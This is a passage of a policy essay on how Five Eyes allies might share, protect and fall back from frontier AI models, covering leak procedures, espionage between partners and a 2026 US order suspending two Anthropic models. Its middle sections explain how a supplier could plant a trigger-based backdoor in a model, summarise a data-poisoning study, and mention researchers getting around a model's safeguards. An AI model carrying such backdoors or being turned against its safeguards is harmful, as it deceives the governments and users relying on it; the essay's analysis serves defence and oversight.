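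2. Contain. The site suspends the suspect's access, replaces any keys the person could have used, and preserves the logs. Investigators then search everything the suspect has copied since getting access. Google took Ding's word that he had deleted the files and did not find the earlier uploads for another three weeks. The owner stops sending weights to the affected site, but leaves other sites and hosted access alone unless there is evidence against them. The 1948 ban did the opposite when it stopped the rocket scientists' training.

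3. Assess jointly. Within two weeks, a team from the developer and each affected government works out what left the building and who may have it. They all see the same evidence. In April 1949 Shedden assured Acheson that there were no leaks in Australia's defence organisation, which may well have been true, but the suspects were diplomats. He also knew nothing of Attlee's letter to Truman until the American ambassador to Australia mentioned it. He was defending the wrong department against a case that nobody had fully explained to him.

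4. Set conditions. The owner lists in writing what the site must change, how inspectors will test each change, and by when. Washington seems never to have given Australia such a list. Chifley founded a security service and Evatt had his staff checked, but neither could know whether that would be enough, and in the end a change of government helped more. Conditions also have to be possible under the partner's own law and labour agreements, as Britain's quarrel over the polygraph showed.

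5. Restore. Access returns in stages as the site passes each test, beginning with test results and finishing with new weights. If the owner wants to hold back a stage after 60 days, it must give a reason connected with the leak. Australia waited until 1953 for full signals exchange, by which time the delay had harmed American intelligence on China. Five years would outlast any model in the original agreement several times over.

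Suppose an engineer at the American developer copies the weights of a model that British intelligence also uses. The company tells London within 48 hours and gives a British investigator the logs. Britain stops sending classified questions to the affected data centre. It keeps running its own copy of the model after checking it for weaknesses the thief might exploit. The joint team finds that one employee could approve his own requests to copy the weights. Britain and the United States then require two people to approve each request, and a month later a tester tries to get around the rule with a single account.

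If the company refused, Britain alone would have little leverage over it. The supply contract could therefore let all the allied customers suspend payment together until the site passes the test.

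## Limiting espionage between partners

The procedure for leaks assumes that the partners are on the same side against a thief, but the thief may work for one of them. The Five Eyes' 1946 agreement contains no promise that members won't spy on one another, though people often cite such a promise as proof that allies can rule this out. The members do seem to follow a convention against spying on each other, but NSA officials have at least drafted rules for breaking it in secret.

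### What the founders wrote

When the papers came out in 2010, AP called the agreement a secret deal not to spy on one another. The closest the text comes to such a promise is its definition of "foreign communications", since the parties agreed to exchange the products of their work on these. The November 1945 draft, released by NSA, defined them as the messages of a foreign country's government, armed forces, parties and departments, and of anyone acting for them. It also included other messages from a foreign country that might contain information of military, political or economic value. It counted every country as foreign except the United States and the members of the British Commonwealth and Empire. The 1956 revision, also released by NSA, kept nearly the same exclusion.

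If NSA had intercepted a cable from the British Treasury in 1957, it would have had no duty to give GCHQ a copy, because the cable was not a "foreign communication" as the agreement defined the term. But nothing in the agreement's main text forbade NSA to read it. NSA would not even have had to report that it was withholding the cable, because the parties had to report what they withheld only when it concerned foreign communications.

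If the drafters had meant to ban mutual spying, they would probably have said so rather than leave readers to infer it from a footnote, though they may have thought it went without saying. They did make it "contrary to this Agreement" to reveal the agreement's existence to outsiders. According to the minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), Redman and Wenger also wanted no doubt about what communication intelligence covered, because people who had not helped to write the agreement would have to use it.

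The definition also doesn't reliably show which countries were safe from interception. India and Pakistan were in the Commonwealth in 1956, yet both appear on the leaked 2013 list of what New Zealand collected for NSA. Either the partners later changed the definition, or calling a country "not foreign" never protected it from interception. In a British court case about intelligence sharing, Mr Justice Burton described the agreement simply as governing the exchange of intelligence on "foreign" communications. A later amendment could contain an actual pledge not to spy on partners, but the public record ends in 1961.

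### Signs of restraint

Five Eyes partners have a "long-standing convention not to target the communications of one another", according to a paper that the Canadian government gave to a member of parliament, quoted by Lawfare, a website on national security law. A former American counter-terrorism official told the makers of PBS's *An Exclusive Club* that the members "don't need to spy on each other". But President Obama said in February 2014 that the United States had no "no spy" agreement with any country, according to an article from the University of Virginia School of Law. These statements are compatible if the partners follow the convention without having signed an agreement.

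Germany demanded a no-spy agreement in 2013, after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. France's president, François Hollande, wanted a similar agreement. Their requests suggest that well-informed outsiders thought Five Eyes members had some protection from spying by one another, though Merkel and Hollande may have relied on the same press accounts as everyone else.

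The NSA's treatment of British data is better evidence, because restraint meant giving up information. Monitoring a suspect also picks up details of the people the suspect talks to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Collects, Retains and Analyzes Communications Data of Innocent Brits*, the NSA used to delete or mask such details when they concerned British people.

The convention against spying on partners may be older than the agreement. In February 1942 Churchill wrote to Roosevelt that British experts had worked out part of the cipher system used by American diplomats, and that he had ordered them to stop when the two countries became allies. Churchill was not an impartial witness. His letter also shows that Britain had been attacking the ciphers of a friendly neutral country.

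### Signs that the restraint has limits

The most direct evidence against a firm rule is a draft NSA directive from January 2005, which Snowden leaked. A university archive lists a four-page extract as NSA's *British - U.S. Communications Intelligence Agreement Memo*. The draft states that the 1946 agreement had "evolved" to include a common understanding that neither government would target the other's people, but that each side had reserved the right to do so alone when its interests required. This supports the view that the norm developed after 1946 and was never absolute.

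The draft would have let NSA target people in partner countries even after their government had refused permission. Computerworld's *Draft memo suggests US spying Five Eyes allies* reports that staff were to hide both the surveillance and the procedure from the partner. TRANSCEND Media Service's *US and UK Struck Secret Deal*, a repost of the Guardian's report, adds that each paragraph had its own classification, so allies could see some but not others. A British official could therefore have read a version that mentioned cooperation and left out the exceptions. There seems to be no public evidence that NSA adopted or used the draft. The headline of the New York Times' *United States Can Spy on Britons Despite Pact, N.S.A. Memo Says* (2013) goes too far, because a draft does not authorise spying.

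A leaked memo shows that the rules on British data changed in 2007. The change let NSA keep and analyse the mobile and fax numbers, email addresses and internet addresses of British people whose data it had picked up by chance. Common Dreams' *Government Leaks Provide First Confirmation NSA Spies UK Citizens* (2013) reports that NSA put the material in databases that other American intelligence and military staff could use. NSA worked out the new policy with GCHQ's liaison office, so its partner knew about the change, which makes the case weak evidence of spying on Britain. But it is strong evidence that a government's consent does little to protect its citizens, who learned of the change six years later.

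Statewatch's *UK-USA* publishes another document, on "non-targetable" second-party countries, territories and individuals. The document describes targeting "foreign nationals overseas" in all five countries as lawful without specific authorisation, and Statewatch concludes that the members can freely spy on each other's populations. But the document's title suggests otherwise, and the document seems to distinguish an agency's legal powers from its policy, which can tell staff not to use them.

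Allies outside the group have had much less protection. In mid-1946, a few months after the signing, French messages supplied half of the US Army's finished signals reporting, according to an NSA history cited by Lux Ex Umbra. French messages were also a major target for Canada. In 2020 The Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had for years secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries. The Germans were taken aback that the Americans would target even NATO members and spare only their closest allies.

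| Evidence | Kind | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "foreign communications", 1945 and 1956 | Official text | No duty to share intercepts of each other; no ban on making them |
| Canadian paper, former American official | Testimony | A convention of restraint |
| Obama's denial | Testimony | No formal agreement |
| German and French requests | Inference | Outsiders believed that members had protection |
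| Deletion of British data before 2007 | Testimony, through press reports | Restraint in daily work |
| Churchill's letter of 1942 | Testimony | Restraint began with the alliance |
| NSA directive of 2005 | Leaked draft | A convention with secret exceptions |
| Change of 2007 | Leaked memo | Partners can relax the rule by consent |
| French traffic in 1946 | Inference from an official history | Being an ally is not enough |

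Most likely, the Five Eyes countries rarely spy on each other, mainly because they would lose a great deal if a partner found out. An ally that gets hosted access to a model without joining the inner group is in a position more like France's in 1946.

### The charge of swapping citizens' data

Critics also accuse the partners of helping each other get around their own laws. If British law makes it hard for GCHQ to read a British citizen's email, the NSA could collect it under American law and hand it over. This would not break the convention against mutual spying, because the target's government would have agreed.

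Spying on a partner is technically easy. As Burton noted, an email from one British address to another may travel through the United States. Mike Frost, a former employee of Canada's CSE, claimed that in 1983 Canadians eavesdropped on two British ministers in London at GCHQ's request, so that Britain could deny having done it. Nobody has confirmed his story.

After Snowden's leaks, Liberty, Privacy International and other groups took the government to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. They objected to GCHQ's receipt of material from two NSA programmes: PRISM, which obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies, and Upstream, which tapped cables. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the arrangements for receiving this material had breached the rights to privacy and free expression because the public could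 not know what safeguards applied. It held that the arrangements had become lawful once the government disclosed a summary of them during the case.

Under the disclosed rules, an agency normally needed a British warrant before it asked for raw intercepts. It could ask without one only in exceptional circumstances, and not as a deliberate way around British law. The government said no agency had made such a request.

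The tribunal did not find that GCHQ had used NSA to evade British law. It worked from assumed facts, including that NSA had obtained the information lawfully. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had concluded in 2013 that GCHQ had a warrant in each PRISM case the committee examined. In June 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had mishandled the communications of Amnesty International and a South African legal charity, but GCHQ had intercepted those itself. There is therefore little public evidence of deliberate swapping, but much better evidence that the rules against it were too secret.

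### Reading a partner's prompts

A developer that hosts a model for an ally is in much the same position as the companies in PRISM, because it holds a foreign government's prompts and its own government may want them. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the data centre, but the server there normally has to decrypt it before the model can answer.

Suppose Canadian trade officials use a model hosted in the United States to prepare for talks with Washington. They ask it to compare three fallback offers on dairy tariffs and to draft a defence of the weakest. Anyone who reads those prompts learns how far Canada will go, probably more clearly than they would from an intercepted phone call. Even someone who sees only the volume and timing of the traffic learns something, for example when questions from the agriculture ministry suddenly increase at midnight.

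The ally could send all its departments' prompts through one gateway that removes names and mixes the traffic. The host country could still read the prompts, but it would be harder to tell who sent them. Officials should use models run on machines at home for subjects on which the host is a rival, such as trade and arms sales, even if those models are older. Using the hosted model to translate a Russian newspaper is less of a concern.

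Unlike the 1946 text, the agreement should also ban the host from spying on a partner by reading its prompts. The ban has to bind the government as well as the developer. According to FAS's *Establish “No Spy Zones”?*, an obscure American statute could make it hard for an administration to accept binding new limits on spying without Congress, so a White House promise may be weaker than it appears. The promise would still give the ally specific grounds for complaint if a leak exposed a breach.

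A further clause should cover a government's requests to its partner for data on its own citizens. British police might find it convenient to ask Washington for a British citizen's conversations with an American model. They should need the same warrant as if the model ran in Britain, and both governments should publish the rule, because the tribunal's objection in 2015 was to secrecy.

### Probing the model

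A recipient can also spy on the supplier. It can train its own model on the outputs of a transferred model, and it can search the transferred model for inputs that make the model reveal data or ignore its instructions. Many of those inputs would probably also work on the related models that American agencies use, so the recipient could develop ways to attack those models without accessing its ally's network.

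AISI does the same kind of probing when it tests a model for safety. The difference is what the tester does with the results, so a ban on probing would stop useful work, while a dishonest partner could continue in private. The agreement could instead require recipients to report any serious weakness within, for example, 30 days. Partners would then have reason to question a capable agency that had run the model for a year and reported nothing. The supplier should never send a version it has trained on its own secrets.

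### Why nobody can prove that a model is clean

A supplier could build a backdoor into a model by training it to behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a department's name, appears in its input. The model might then give subtly wrong answers, or write software with a flaw that the supplier knows how to exploit. Crypto AG's customers bought machines with hidden weaknesses, and most did not find out for decades.

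Testing can find a backdoor but cannot show that none exists. If the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need more than 300 million years to try them all. Reading the weights helps little because, unlike lines of ordinary software, they don't correspond to individual instructions. Researchers can look for suspicious patterns inside the network, but they may miss them.

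An honest supplier cannot be sure either, because somebody else may have poisoned its training data. In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

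The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but was unreliable with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough, even though they made up only about 0.00016% of its training tokens. This contradicted the common expectation, which the researchers shared, that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, making larger models harder to poison. The researchers trained 72 models in all, with different random starting points and amounts of data, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

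The study has important limits. Users would notice gibberish, and a spy would want something less obvious. The study did not establish that 250 documents could teach a model to plant flaws in software. Its largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and none of its models went through the full safety training and data filtering that a commercial developer would apply. An outside attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set. None of these limits would stop a dishonest supplier, which controls the whole process and can use as many documents as it likes.

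Inspecting a sample of the training data can easily miss poisoned documents. If a collection of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of a million has only about a 22% chance of including any. Inspectors would need to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance, and they would still have to recognise the poison. Automated filters can search the whole collection, but only for patterns that somebody has thought of.

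### What to check and what to take on trust

| Question | What a partner can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the host read our prompts? | Contract terms, and records that joint staff can see | What happens to copies outside those records |
| Did we receive the model that the supplier uses? | A digital fingerprint of the weights file | Under ordinary hosted access, which file answers each prompt |
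| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Its behaviour on tests that the partner keeps secret | Its behaviour on everything else |
| Is the training data clean? | Samples, filters and records of origin | That the records are complete |
| Is the recipient hoarding weaknesses? | Whether it reports any | What it leaves out |

Comparing fingerprints is the easiest of these checks. A computer reduces the whole file to a short number, which almost certainly changes if even one weight does. If American agencies use the same file for their own secret work, their government has a good reason not to allow a hidden flaw that an enemy might find. The check is not conclusive, because the flaw could be triggered by a phrase that only Canadian officials use.

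A partner that cannot check a shared model for hidden triggers can still limit the damage. A model on an isolated network cannot send secrets out, but it can still give bad answers, so important decisions should not depend on one model alone. Rewording each prompt before it reaches the model would break up a trigger made of random characters, but not one based on the prompt's subject.

For software, the partner could have a second model from an unrelated developer review the code the first one writes. A deliberate flaw would then have to get past a reviewer that the first supplier did not train. An open Chinese model might do this well, because its developer is unlikely to be helping an American company hide anything. There are reasons to keep such a model off a classified network, but it could do little harm on a separate machine with no outside connection and only unclassified code to read.

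## Planning for a partner that withdraws access

An ally can lose access to a borrowed model if the owner's government stops the supply, however carefully the ally has tested the model and guarded against hidden flaws. In political disputes, Five Eyes governments have kept their partnership going by withholding only part of the intelligence they share. Such partial cuts were much harder to make with AI models in 2026.

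### New Zealand and the Caribbean

New Zealand's Labour Party, led by David Lange, won the July 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried them, so early in 1985 the new government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The Reagan administration cancelled joint exercises and reduced the intelligence it sent to Wellington. In August 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty.

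New Zealand stayed in the signals partnership throughout. The journalist Nicky Hager, who interviewed signals staff for his 1996 book *Secret Power*, found that New Zealand kept intercepting messages for the other members and still received a good deal in return. Lange wrote in the book's foreword that as prime minister he had not known how closely the country was tied into the network. The exchange probably continued mainly because the other three members had not joined the American cut, Washington still wanted coverage of the South Pacific, and the agencies' systems were hard to separate. According to an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, intelligence ties were fully restored in August 2009, 24 years after the dispute began.

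In the Caribbean case, the smaller partner reportedly withheld intelligence from the larger one. In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. In November CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on suspected drug boats because officials thought the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit. For years Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find such boats so that it could stop them and arrest the crews. The British government would not comment on intelligence matters, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false.

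If CNN was right, Britain objected to one use of its intelligence and withheld only what supported that use. Nobody reported any effect on the wider signals exchange, on which Britain depends far more than the United States does. The American ban on sharing intelligence with Australia in 1948 was much broader, but it followed a leak. In a political quarrel, both sides usually expect to need each other again, which gives them a reason to limit what they withhold.

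### The sequence in 2026

The table counts days from 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two models.

| Date | Day | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | −51 | OpenAI is reported to be briefing Five Eyes governments on a cyber model | Unnamed sources |
| 9 June | −3 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Company statement |
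| 12 June | 0 | Commerce bars foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models off for everyone | Company statement; a US official confirmed the letter |
| 15–17 June | 3–5 | G7 governments discuss access for "trusted partners" | Unnamed diplomats; the French president on the record |
| 26 June | 14 | Commerce lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5 | Commerce secretary's letter, quoted in the press |
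| 30 June | 18 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | US and company statements |
| 1 July | 19 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Company statement |
| 25–26 August | 74–75 | Ministers of the five countries promise "timely access" | Official communiqué |
| 24 September | 104 | The White House is reported to have asked developers to keep new models from AISI | Unnamed sources, one of them a British official |
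| 12 October | 122 | Britain announces that AISI will have access again | British minister on the record |

Until June, OpenAI and Anthropic had been widening access to their models. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to vet Five Eyes members and sign them up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with looser limits on security work. Government applicants faced the same vetting as commercial customers. Reuters could not verify the story (*OpenAI briefs US agencies, Five Eyes on new cybersecurity product, Axios reports*, 2026). Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

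Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected network defenders. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody and left its other models running. An anonymous source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to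 act and no earlier warning of a security threat, but this is only one side's account.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, as Just Security explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the power as unprecedented. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. The lesson for an ally is that hosted access had seemed to fall outside export control until this order.

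### Whether Five Eyes nationals were exempt

The June order applied to every foreign national, and Five Eyes nationals never had a separate exemption. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the order covered citizens of allied states. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that it covered allied cyber defenders.

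Britain reportedly asked for special treatment. A source told the Telegraph that the request had "zero chance", and officials suggested that any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The Telegraph's sources were anonymous, but their predictions proved correct.

The first relaxation favoured American employers. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted a list of institutions and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions. A British engineer at an American bank on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but one at GCHQ could not. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for everyone. In return, Anthropic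 agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Allies did not immediately get Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it within days of getting an offer. Its cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

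### Promises made after the shut-off

At the G7 summit in Evian, officials from several countries raised wider access with Lutnick, mainly on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. The difference matters because a list of companies could leave out an ally's intelligence agency. President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reports. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI could affect finance and jobs. The summit ended without a published access scheme.

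The home affairs and security ministers who met in Sydney in August went further, promising "timely access" in a communiqué published by the Department of Home Affairs. They did not define "timely" or say what would happen if access stopped. Their departments do not issue American export licences, so the promise did not bind the officials who had cut off access in June.

Within a week of the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, according to the Financial Times. British officials reportedly worried about a "wider protectionist shift" (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). But AISI still had some access, as it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit a second model within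 a month.

Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, and the request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave AISI no reason for withholding the model, so it remains unclear whether the company was already following the request at that point. In public, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with Washington and the companies.

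The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and Narayan, the AI minister, announced it the next day. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. The Trump administration did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. Most of the public evidence for the request and its withdrawal therefore comes from London and from unnamed sources, so an ally would be unwise to treat the result as a settled American commitment.

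Britain has since tied itself more closely to the same suppliers. On 24 October the government announced £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to search critical infrastructure for flaws, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. For a new biosecurity laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic promised "trusted access" to their models and up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using the models, which would be unusable during another shut-off.

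### The case for going first, and the complaint

Washington has a good argument for securing American systems before partners receive new models. A model that finds unknown flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each extra group of users gives a thief another set of accounts to steal. An ally that waits two weeks and then gets the same repairs may lose little.

The argument for giving American defenders a head start is stronger for software that only they use, such as a program that an American power company runs and can quietly fix. But PHP, a programming language that many websites use, runs on British servers too, and a head start for American defenders would leave those servers exposed for longer. On 22 October governments, including Britain's, and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, according to AFP's *Britain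 pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Keeping AISI out also removes a tester that might find such flaws first. Britain lost access even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Later evidence makes the June order harder to defend. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that several older models and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified. If that is right, the order kept little from adversaries that they could not already get. But officials had to decide before those tests, and they reportedly had a separate worry about Mythos users with links to China. A short emergency stop may have been reasonable, but the government could have paired it with a way to quickly restore access for allied agencies that it already trusted with secrets.

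The allies' main complaint is that they depended on a service that could stop without notice, published criteria or anyone to appeal to. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes a similar criticism of the executive order of 2 June, which gives the US government a voluntary first look at models that cross a classified threshold. But the allies had never obtained a promise of notice, and they were partly responsible for their dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar point two days after the order, saying in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that nobody had done anything wrong yet, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

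### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would have done in June 2026 | Who could still defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Kept both models running, unless the US declared an emergency | Washington | The owner must go on serving a partner it may distrust |
| Guaranteed minimum service | Kept an older model running, as happened anyway | Washington, by widening the order | Small |
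| Copy in escrow | Given the ally the new model, if the US had licensed the release beforehand | Washington, by revoking the licence before release | A secure site, idle chips and regular updates |
| Second supplier | Kept a rival's existing models available | Washington, if both suppliers are American | Two contracts and two sets of tests |
| Open model | Kept working throughout | Nobody abroad, once the ally has a copy | Older capability, and the ally's own chips |

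Requiring 90 days' notice before a government withdraws access would work for ordinary disputes. If the United States wanted to punish Canada over dairy tariffs, for example, both sides would have time to settle. But no government would accept a 90-day delay after discovering a dangerous flaw, so the agreement needs an emergency exception, which officials would be tempted to use in ordinary disputes too. The drafters could limit each emergency stop to seven days and require the government withdrawing access to show its evidence to the ally's named contacts before extending the stop.

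The owner would guarantee a minimum service during those seven days by promising to keep the previous model running at a stated volume, unless it had evidence against that model too. Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8 in June, but only because the government had not included it in the order. Washington might accept this guarantee fairly easily, since it would only have to keep allowing a model it already allowed.

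With escrow, an independent holder keeps a copy of the weights and releases it under agreed conditions, for example if service has stopped for more than seven days without evidence against the ally. Choosing a holder outside the United States is not enough. The June order required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, so a holder in Ottawa could have broken American law by giving the model to CSE. Washington would have to license the release when it licensed the deposit, and even then it could revoke the licence. The weights would also be no use without enough chips and people who had practised running them.

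A second supplier protects an ally if one company fails or raises its prices, but it offers less protection if the US government restricts access. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 available in June, but on 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request. To be independent of Washington, the second supplier would have to be outside the United States, and its model would probably be weaker.

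An open model is the only one of these remedies that an ally can adopt without anyone's agreement. AISI found that open models lag four to seven months behind frontier models on cyber tasks, which is tolerable for a few weeks of emergency use. A cautious agency would run a Chinese open model on an isolated network and treat its answers as leads to check.

The allies could also take an easier step, based on Lutnick's letter of 26 June. He restored access for an attached list of trusted institutions, and he could have added GCHQ and CSE to it. The allies could ask Washington to agree on such a list now, name an official responsible for it, and exempt the listed institutions from any future order that does not concern them. This would not stop a president from deliberately cutting off an ally, but it might well prevent an ally from losing access because nobody had considered it when writing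 an order.

An ally with little money should start with the open model and the minimum service, then seek a place on the list. Escrow makes sense mainly for the few tasks where an older model would be inadequate and a stoppage could kill people.

### Eighteen days without the main model

Suppose a Canadian team uses Fable 5 to search government software for flaws. The team normally scans 40 systems a day and finds four serious flaws, so in 18 days it would scan 720 systems and find 72 flaws. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, an order arrives withdrawing the team's access to the model.

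The duty officer first needs to know which programs use the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback behaviour. Fallback behaviour matters most for a security team. A program that switches to a weaker model without notice is worse than one that stops working, because it may report that a system is clean when Fable 5 would have found a flaw.

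A team without a plan might need five days to trace every connection, choose a replacement and get it approved. A prepared team keeps a register of its connections and has already approved an older model from the same company, so it switches in a day. If the older model finds three of every four serious flaws, and an open model used as a second scanner catches half of what it misses, the two together would find seven of every eight.

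| Preparation | Days without scanning | Serious flaws missed, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| No plan; older model after five days | 5 | 33 |
| Older model after one day | 1 | 21 |
| Older model and open model after one day | 1 | About 13 |

In the first row, the team misses 20 flaws during the five idle days and one on each of the remaining 13. These rates are invented, but a real team can and should measure its own by running every approved model on a private set of perhaps 50 known flaws. If the older model often misses flaws in login systems, for example, analysts can check those systems by hand, starting with those that anyone can reach from the internet.

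From day 14, American agencies on Lutnick's list have Mythos 5 again. The Canadians could ask one of them to scan their most important systems and send back the results, much as New Zealand kept receiving intelligence through partners that had no quarrel with it. The Canadians would have to show the Americans code with unrepaired flaws. Lawyers would also have to confirm that sending the results abroad was allowed, because Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading of the June order could cover foreigners who receive a model's outputs remotely.

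The controls end on day 18, and Fable 5 returns the next day with a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. The team therefore has to retest the model on its 50 known flaws before trusting it as much as it used to.

The team also has a backlog of 720 systems that Fable 5 has not scanned. If it can raise its pace to 60 systems a day, 20 of those can come from the backlog, which would then take 36 days to clear, twice as long as the interruption. If 180 of the backlogged systems face the internet, the team can scan those first and finish them in nine days.

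A team that relied on Mythos 5 might have waited much longer, as the European agency's three-month wait suggests. Planners should therefore test their fallback against stoppages of both 18 and 90 days. They can begin by switching off the main model for one working day every few months, without warning the analysts, and counting the programs that nobody remembered were using it.
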